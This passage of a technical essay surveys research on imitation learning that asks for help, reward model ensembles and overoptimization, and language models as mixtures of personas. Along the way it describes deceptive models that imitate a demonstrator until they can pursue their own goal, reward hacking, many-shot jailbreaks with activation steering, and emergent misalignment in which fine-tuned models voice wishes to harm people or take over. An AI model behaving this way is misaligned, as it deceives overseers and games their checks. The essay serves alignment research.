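In the corridor example, the two policies follow their goals 80% of the time and have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha=0.1$, the lowest probability that either policy gives each direction is 0.2, so the agent asks with the remaining probability of 0.6. If the demonstrator answers the first two questions by stepping left, the rightward policy's weight falls to 0.04. This is below $\alpha$, so that policy drops out of the leading group and the agent follows the coin policy without asking.

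Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three clients. A client quits if there is strong evidence that someone is choosing features with the wrong probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million candidate policies and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps per run required a recommendation, and the imitator made about 96% of these without help.

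### What the theorem guarantees

The proof assumes realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates and has positive prior weight $w$. The true policy then stays in the leading group forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, for example, that probability is at least 99%.

While the true policy is in the group, the lowest probability that any policy in it assigns to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. For other actions, asking can raise the total to as much as $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability. This excess could build up over many steps, which is one reason the proof also has to limit how often the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is finite, so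 questions become rarer over time.

The main theorem covers events, such as a crash, within a fixed number of steps. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the true policy stays in the leading group. The upper bound on the imitator's probability approaches zero as the demonstrator's does. The theorem also assumes that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, it doesn't require an environment that can restart after a mistake.

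The numerical limits are very loose. With two actions, $\alpha=0.1$ and $w=0.6$, the limit for a ten-step run falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about $10^{-95}$. In the travel example, if all candidates start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the imitator asked fewer than 500 times. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

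Realizability is also hard to satisfy. The proof covers a finite or countable list of policies, but in a network with continuous weights, each exact setting has prior probability zero. Rounding the weights makes the list finite, but may leave the true policy with a very small $w$, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real cases no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly.

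### Whether SGD can supply the leading policies

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced the paper. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained for. The main worry in the discussion was a model that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until it has a good opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. The imitator guards against this because the true policy would disagree with such a model at that moment, and the disagreement would make the imitator ask a question.

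A commenter who coined the term "inner alignment" objected that SGD is more like picking the single most probable hypothesis than keeping several. A local search finds whichever model is easiest to reach. If that model is deceptive, a correct model elsewhere in weight space doesn't help, because nothing uses it. Another commenter suggested collecting several models by training from different random starts or by adding noise to the search. The first commenter replied that such models would probably be highly correlated.

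When a third commenter raised the same worry about ensembles, the paper's author agreed that the members' errors may be correlated and claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealized Bayesian reasoning. The hundred BERT runs provide evidence both for and against this worry, since they shared mistakes on some sentence pairs and disagreed about others.

The number of questions the imitator needs can grow with the number of policies. This happens if each wrong policy differs from the demonstrator on just one decision, and that decision is different for each policy, because every question then eliminates only one policy. For demonstrators that never act randomly, one commenter in the discussion sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, in which the imitator asks only if harmful policies could have determined which of two actions it favors. If harmful policies hold at most $\epsilon$ of the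 prior and the true policy holds at least $\delta$, this rule needs roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$ questions.

That number is manageable unless harmful policies are much more probable than the true one. A commenter and the paper's author disagreed about whether they are, and neither had a way to measure it. The commenter thought the true policy could easily take 100 more bits to specify than a harmful one, which would make the ratio about $2^{100}$. The author expected the harmful policy to take more bits, because a deceptive policy has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also when to depart from it.

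### Keeping an optimizer close to the demonstrator

An imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers usually then train it for reward. They often limit how far the new policy departs from a base policy by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares two base policies: an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over candidate policies, and the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues.

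Suppose the demonstrator always heads for the coin, but the posterior still puts 0.4 on a policy that always goes right. For a single decision, the penalty for going right is the logarithm of one over its probability under the base policy. If the base policy is the posterior average, the penalty is $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$, which a modest reward could outweigh. If the base policy is the demonstrator's true policy, the penalty is infinite. It is also infinite with the cautious imitator, because one of the leading policies never goes right. The paper proves that, for small enough $\alpha$, the cautious imitator constrains the optimizer at least as strongly as the true policy would.

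In this example, however, the cautious imitator also assigns zero probability to going left, because the rightward policy never goes left. Every action then has an infinite penalty. The paper's solution is to let the optimizer decline to act and ask for help, as the imitator does.

### When a weighted average gives up the true goal

An agent that maximizes a weighted average of utilities has no such veto. In a forum post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks whether uncertainty about the goal protects against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about when optimized hard. Demski first objects that averaging several slightly wrong goals produces another slightly wrong goal.

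Demski then supposes that the true goal is among the candidates and asks how much weight it needs. The weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one goal against another, but doesn't reserve any share of the results for the true goal. If the true goal has a weight below one half, the agent can still choose the worst possible outcome for it when that outcome is good enough for all the others.

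This can happen even to the most probable candidate. Suppose the coin goal has a weight of 0.4, and "go right" and "reach the end wall" have 0.3 each. With the coin on the left, going left scores 0.4 and going right scores 0.6, because going right satisfies both of the other goals. The agent therefore goes right and ignores the coin completely.

Demski expects real candidates to overlap more than this, because they all fit the same evidence about what people want. But they are likely to agree most on familiar plans. A powerful search also covers unfamiliar plans, where candidates differ more and a majority can outvote the one that rates a plan as bad.

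To illustrate the lack of pressure to compromise, Demski describes in the comments an agent that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. If a paperclip and a staple take the same amount of material, making only paperclips, only staples or any mixture scores the same. If staples take slightly less material, the agent makes only staples. It might make an object that serves as both, but only if that object takes less than about twice the material of a paperclip.

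Stuart Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if utility is roughly proportional to resources. If a goal loses utility steeply when something essential to it runs short, the agent has a reason to protect that goal. Let the true goal have weight 0.4 and receive a share $x$ of the resources, while the other goals have a combined utility of $1-x$. If the true goal's utility is $x$, the best choice is $x=0$. If its utility is $\sqrt{x}$, the agent maximizes

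$$0.4\sqrt{x}+0.6(1-x)$$

which gives $x=\tfrac19$. The true goal then keeps a third of its maximum utility. This limits the sacrifice but is still a large loss, and the agent makes the concession only if its model of the goal includes the steep loss. Armstrong agrees that the designers would have to supply this information and that the argument needs realizability.

Demski mentions multiplying the utilities instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents. If each utility is proportional to the resources its goal receives, the agent would maximize $x^{0.4}(1-x)^{0.6}$ and give the true goal 40% of the resources. An agent that maximizes the product never reduces one goal's utility to zero if it can avoid it, and rescaling a utility doesn't change its choice. But someone would still have to decide what counts as zero for each goal.

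Another commenter thought the agent could avoid the problem by asking questions, since information is most valuable when the candidates disagree. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks and that some candidates may differ in ways that no available evidence can reveal. Eventually the agent would stop asking and optimize whatever mixture remained.

A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports Demski's concern about strong optimization. It gives conditions under which a capable enough agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes ends in catastrophe, unless the reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. An average of candidate goals with fixed weights is itself a fixed reward function, so averaging helps only if it adds enough of this information. Under the same conditions,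 limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. The theorem doesn't cover imitation, where the objective scores actions directly.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested combinations of candidate goals most extensively in language models. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Optimizing against a reward model can produce responses that score well but people dislike, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimization. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons form something like a mixture of candidate goals.

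Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained five smaller ones on its choices. The five shared the same pretraining and data but had different seeds. The team compared the average score, the lowest score (worst-case scoring), and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

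Here $\bar R$ is the average of the $k$ scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one response gets scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, and another gets 6 from every model. The first response has the higher average, 6.6 to 6. The second ranks higher under worst-case scoring, 6 to 1, and under the penalized average with $\lambda=0.5$, 6 to 2.7. A low score from one model can therefore block a response, which helps if that model is right, but a good response is lost if it is wrong.

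The team first tested best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the ensemble picks the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, worst-case and penalized scoring showed no overoptimization, but averaging showed some when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over the typical single reward model.

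With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with the addition of a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final result considerably worse.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

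The team used ensembles of five reward models to choose among summaries. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% for a typical single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Averaging was usually the best method or close to it, and worst-case scoring generally did worse than the alternatives.

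The two studies disagree about worst-case scoring. This may be because Coste and colleagues searched through far more responses, up to 12,500 compared with 64, which gave a single faulty reward model more chances to distort the average. The studies also used different labels and models, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Reward models from one pretraining run start with the same internal features, and fine-tuning on the same comparisons does little to make them use those features differently. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when they selected the responses one reward model scored highest, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate them, while reward models from different pretraining runs gave them much lower scores.

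Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose from roughly 8% in the comparison data to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Training on summarization doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them. They suggest that optimization moves the responses far from the comparison data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

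Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose that the error of judge $j$ is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and the $u_j$ are independent. With $J$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

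Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that varies between them, and the part they share doesn't affect how much they disagree. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases using the scores alone, so outside evidence of quality is necessary.

In the tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true number of equivalent independent judges could be higher, because the tests measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

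They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32. Ranking answers by the judges' average score found a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when ranking by their lowest score and 7.5% when using the best single judge. No rule was reliably better than the average at finding correct answers.

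More varied judges may still not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving.

These failures don't contradict *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which proves that optimizing a reward model also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's responses, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models helps. But averaging can't remove the error that the reward models share.

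*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of responses that look unlike the language model's usual ones, rather than relying only on disagreement between reward models. This could catch an error that every reward model makes, if the penalty is large for unusual responses and small for typical ones. However, a response could also lose points because it is unusually good.

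### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance consistently, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask tended to do so only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

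That would explain why the agent asks its questions late. An agent that hasn't learned to represent the coin has no reason to hesitate when it runs past one, since it isn't weighing the coin against the end of the level. An agent can ask about a disagreement between goals only if it has at least two candidate goals that recommend different actions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose learning several reward hypotheses from the training levels instead of one.

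### What the ensemble has to contain

The safeguard works dependably only if at least one member has the intended goal. Worst-case scoring then can't give a plan a higher score than it would get under the intended goal, if all the scores are on a common scale. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because one member that greatly overrates a bad plan can outweigh the rest. An agent that asks whenever its members disagree would also ask before doing anything that is bad under the intended goal but good under another member's goal.

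A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposes a weaker condition. No member needs to have exactly the intended goal, as long as at least one member rejects each plan that is unacceptable under that goal. It can be a different member for each plan. Demski found this plausible and worth formalizing. The condition is hard to check in advance because nobody can list all the plans that a powerful search might find.

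The agent also consults the intended goal only if that goal has enough weight. In the earlier example where both rules fitted the training levels equally well, the odds after 100,000 episodes were about 670 to 1 against the coin rule, a weight of about 0.0015. With $\alpha=0.01$, the imitator would drop that rule and go right without asking. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.001 would keep the coin rule in the leading group, but it would also admit other improbable rules, so the imitator would ask more often.

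## Observations of language models: one network that holds many behaviours

In CoinRun, a single agent usually follows one rule, and a mixture of rules appears only in an average over several networks. This contrast is less clear in language models, which are trained on text by many authors. The best guess at the next word depends on who is writing, so one network can represent many sources of text, give each a probability, and change those probabilities as the text continues.

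### Averaging over sources

Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ the next word and $s$ a possible source, such as an author or a type of document. An ideal predictor computes

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s)$$

The formula has the same form as the Bayesian model average, with sources in place of weight settings. But here a single network with fixed weights can supply every term.

Suppose a language model learns from written records of CoinRun games in which the coin is in various places. Coin seekers played 60% of the games, players whose goal is to go right played the rest, and each player follows their goal in 80% of steps. When a new record begins with the coin on the left, the ideal predictor updates on each step, just as the agent in the corridor updated on its own actions. A few steps to the left therefore make it almost certain that the player is a coin seeker. An agent trained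 by reward in levels where the coin is always at the far right has no comparable reason to represent both kinds of player.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with first applying this idea to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues call the sources concepts. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a word from each. Each training document comes from a single concept.

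A prompt differs from ordinary text because it joins separate examples. It might list famous people with their nationalities, whereas a real biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's prediction still approaches the best one for the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence for that concept than the unnatural joins can cancel. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those in the training data (realizability).

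They tested the idea on about 10 million words of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from one concept, more examples did not raise accuracy.

### What remains uncertain once the source is known

A posterior over weights adds a second average outside the first:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(w\mid D)\Big[\sum_s p(s\mid x,w)\,p(y\mid x,s,w)\Big]dw$$

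The sum describes one network's uncertainty about the source, and the integral describes uncertainty about which network is right. A longer context can resolve the uncertainty about the source while barely changing the uncertainty about the network.

For example, two networks may agree that the current player is a coin seeker. The next level contains a blue coin and a yellow gem, neither of which appeared in the training records. One network predicts that the player will go to the coin, and the other predicts the gem. More of this player's ordinary games wouldn't show which is right, because both networks already predict those equally well. Someone who has only one of the networks gets a confident answer and no sign of the disagreement.

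In Xie and colleagues' tests on artificial text with 64 examples in the prompt, their largest transformer chose the right word 84.7% of the time. A recurrent network chose it 95.8% of the time, although its loss on familiar documents was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). Loss on familiar documents therefore did not determine how well a network inferred the source from an unusual prompt.

A 60/40 prediction from one language model may match the frequencies in its training text, so it doesn't show that the model has averaged over other networks that fit the same text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly argues that transformers can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but that this doesn't imply that gradient training applies Bayes' rule to the weights.

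### A blend of two strategies

A posterior might still describe what training does to a network's behaviour, even if it fails as a description of the weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested this on three kinds of task. One was the regression problem with the memorizing and ridge predictors, another was classification, and the third was guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. In each, a memorizing predictor $M$ competes with a generalizing predictor $G$, which plays the part of ridge and isn't limited to the training pool. They modelled the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two, with log-odds

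$$\log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the predictors' complexities, measured as the size of each one's code and data after compression. This is the trade-off between fit and complexity that Carroll and colleagues proposed, now with a measure of complexity that allows numerical predictions.

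The team fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using transformers from 11 training runs at a time. Across 72 such comparisons, the blend explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs on regression and matched 92% of their answers in classification. The rank correlation on the urn task was 0.97. The posterior odds here predict a blend inside each network, whereas the counting experiments measured the share of separate runs that ended in each solution.

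The formula also suggests why some transformers in the earlier regression experiment never left ridge. The predicted time until the memorizing predictor takes over is

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the time. With a large pool, the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, so $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the time can grow without limit.

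Under strict Bayesian updating, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$, so $\alpha$ would be 0. The fitted exponent gives later data less weight, which Wurgaft and colleagues justify by the power laws that training losses usually follow. They tested the blend only on sequences from the training pool and leave unfamiliar tasks to future work, even though the two predictors differ most on those tasks.

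### Belief in a persona

The blend's weights change during training. In a finished model, a prompt can shift the balance between characters, or personas. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, with five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asks whether the model would make a particular statement. Three sets describe psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personalities, and the other two describe moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona.

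The team also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. To find the vector, they took the average activity on prompts that show the trait and subtracted the average on prompts that do not. In their model, examples provide evidence for the persona and steering changes its prior odds, so the two effects add up:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona}\mid x)}{1-p(\text{persona}\mid x)}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

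$N$ is now the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. Suppose $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the persona's probability is 0.2% with no examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16. A small amount of steering can therefore make a large difference when the prompt is already close to this crossover.

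The real model behaved much like this. Predictions for steering strengths that the team left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. The formula is therefore useful for anticipating many-shot jailbreaks, in which many examples in a prompt lead a model to comply with harmful requests.

The formula has four adjustable numbers per persona, which makes smooth curves easier to fit. Here too, the exponent gives later examples less weight. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than single answers. It allows only for a persona and its opposite, and it holds only for moderate steering. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

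### Reading the weights inside the network

If a network represents a distribution over sources, its internal activity may contain the probabilities. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from known sources, such as rolls of differently biased dice. For each die they calculated a task vector, which is the average internal activity after many rolls of that die minus the average over all dice. After only a few rolls, the activity should then be approximately

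$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\theta_k$ is the task vector of die $k$ and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the latest roll. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Yan and colleagues found that they approximate the posterior probabilities of the dice and settle on the right die as the rolls accumulate.

Because the exact posterior is known, this is closer to a direct observation of the mixture than a curve fitted to outputs. Yan and colleagues report that, in the persona setting of Bigelow and colleagues, the corresponding coefficients in a pretrained language model also follow the evidence much as a posterior would, though the comparison is looser because the true sources are unknown. The task vectors failed when each sequence contained a hidden string of balanced brackets, for which no short summary of the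 context was sufficient.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model ordinary stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. A linear formula could predict these ratings from the model's internal activity on the story, before any question about emotions. Steering that activity also shifted the later ratings. The experiment shows that the model tracks these qualities, but not that it updates them by Bayes' rule, because a rating of 7 for sadness isn't a 70% probability that the story is sad.

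### What post-training does to the characters

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which rewards or demonstrates good replies in dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the post-trained model still works largely by simulating a character. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

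The version on a discussion forum, *the persona selection model*, states the claim formally. Pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training episode then acts as evidence. If the developers train the model to answer $y$ to the input $x$, the weight of each persona $c$ changes as

$$p(c\mid x,y)\propto p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

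The result is still a distribution, so chance and the current conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. A many-shot jailbreak would work by supplying overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with every request.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the formula is exact, and they consider a strict reading, in which fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained distribution, too strong for the evidence. In one test, a user promised to ask a harmless probability question if a coin landed heads and to request help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message with the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 such messages, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a pure predictor of coin flips should. Post-training had therefore changed the model's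 predictions of the user's text as well as the Assistant's replies.

Knowing the personas may also not be enough if post-training creates a new mechanism for choosing between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows only about events up to 2020. Developers then train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads its users although neither persona is dishonest. Some researchers go further and suspect that the network has its own goals behind every persona. Marks and colleagues leave open which view is right.

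### Emergent misalignment as a shift of weight

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is striking evidence for this account. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, or at least subversive or sarcastic, so the training raises the weight of those characters.

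This could take very little evidence. Suppose a helpful character has a weight of 0.999 and a malicious one 0.001, and that the helpful character inserts a flaw in a program with probability 1% and the malicious one with probability 50%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one by 50, so three programs raise them from about 1 to 1,000 to about 125 to 1.

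The same calculation explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful character will write it about as readily as a malicious one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds between the two characters hardly change, as the equal-fit rule implies. In experiments, models trained on the same insecure code with prompts that requested it did not become broadly misaligned.

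Interpretability research also supports this. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. Strengthening the feature increased misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a character type the model had already learned.

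These findings don't establish that fine-tuning only moved weight between fixed characters. In the formula for averaging over sources, training can change $p(s\mid x)$, the weight of each character, or $p(y\mid x,s)$, what a given character does. A helpful character who has become somewhat malicious could produce the same average behaviour as more weight on wholly malicious characters. A mechanism outside the personas could also be responsible. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of features in their setting exist only after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that such new features may be harder to interpret than old ones, which would make the persona account look better supported than it is.

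Longer conversations could help distinguish the first two explanations. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are malicious. If these answers come from a wholly malicious character that persists throughout a conversation, two answers in a row should both be malicious 20% of the time. If every conversation has the same slightly corrupted character, whose answers vary independently, this should happen only 4% of the time. A result near 4% would be evidence against a shift between fixed characters. A result near 20% would be less decisive, because a model that copies the tone of its earlier answers could also produce it.

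### Tests of Bayes' rule

Inference over sources has consequences that researchers can test without knowing what the sources are. In the game records, a first step to the left, with probability 0.56, raises the coin seekers' weight from 0.6 to 0.86, and a step to the right, with probability 0.44, lowers it to 0.27. The average after one step is

$$0.56\times0.857+0.44\times0.273=0.6$$

so the weight does not change on average. This is the martingale property. A model that has only generated its own next step has learned nothing new about the player, so its average belief should stay where it was.

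In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a form of this property on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using artificial data whose order carries no information, such as independent coin flips. A Bayesian model should give the next flip and the hundredth the same probability of heads, when its predictions for the hundredth are averaged over its own guesses about the flips in between. The models roughly met this requirement over short continuations, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

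Drift would matter for an agent that acts on a mixture over goals. If the agent treats its own actions as evidence about its goal, it matches an agent that draws a single goal and keeps it, but only if its updates follow Bayes' rule. With drift, it could start with a probability of 0.6 on the coin goal and end up pursuing the coin in 80% of runs.

The test assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian predictor that allows for changes in the coin's bias over time could give different predictions for the next flip and the hundredth. Failing the test therefore rules out Bayesian inference under that assumption, but perhaps not under others. Wurgaft and colleagues make a related point about the generalizing predictor, which some researchers called non-Bayesian because it ignores the training pool. It is optimal for the distribution that the pool came from, and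 a prior that favours simplicity can justify using it.

Other tests mostly find approximate agreement with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in simulated trials approximated Bayesian updating well by default but departed from it in predictable ways, even when instructed to follow it.

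*Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment using the Bayesian requirement that a starting belief should not predict the direction in which it will change. A model that starts at 70% confidence and ends at 80% on average after reasoning violates this requirement. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same requirement to a model's successive answers and examines ways to stabilize them.

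### Training a model to update correctly

Developers can also train for Bayesian behaviour directly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that recommend flights to a user. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each.

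The team compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. One learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant doesn't know the user's preferences. The other learned from the user's true choices. On new conversations, the first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model was close to the 33% expected by chance.

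The Bayesian version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. With unlimited data, training on true choices would also teach a model the correct probability of each choice given the evidence. The gap therefore suggests that ordinary training on a limited number of correct answers can leave a model well short of the Bayesian prediction.

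Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the Bayesian one. Inserting a different belief into the Bayesian version only partly changed its recommendations, and no single layer or word position accounted for the whole effect. Moving its beliefs into the other version improved that version's recommendations, but not to the Bayesian version's level. A network can thus contain fairly good beliefs and still use them poorly, so decoded beliefs are not enough to predict what an agent will do.

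### When no source fits

Posterior weights always add up to one, so a mixture can put nearly all its weight on one source even when every source is a poor match. Suppose a context has a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the coin seekers and $10^{-33}$ under the players who go right, with equal prior weights. The coin seekers then receive 99.9% of the posterior, although the context may come from a player of neither kind.

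Xie and colleagues found that their small transformer could not pick up the task from the examples when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training text. They suggest that a model might still handle a new combination of familiar parts, such as known subject matter in an unfamiliar sentence structure.

Yan and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough different dice could often predict a new die's rolls from the frequencies of its earlier rolls. The network encoded these frequencies in directions of its internal activity that were nearly at right angles to the task vectors. These directions did not appear when the network was trained on too few dice. One network can therefore contain both a way to average over known sources and a way to predict unknown ones.

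In the blend of Wurgaft and colleagues, the weights on the memorizing and generalizing predictors depend only on training and stay the same throughout a sequence, whereas Bayes' rule would update them after each observation. Suppose the training pool contains only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new urn produces 50 red balls in a row. The memorizing predictor still gives the next ball a 0.80 probability of being red, while the generalizing predictor gives it 0.98. The 50 red balls are about 2,700 times as probable under the generalizing predictor, so Bayes' rule would move nearly all the weight to it unless training had left it very improbable.

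A large assistant may also switch to a behaviour that nobody intended. Marks and colleagues report that when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a long piece of code, apparently because the message resembled a placeholder in a program. Nasr and colleagues found that assistants told to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling their pretraining data. In both cases the model seems to have stopped simulating the Assistant and gone back to continuing a document.

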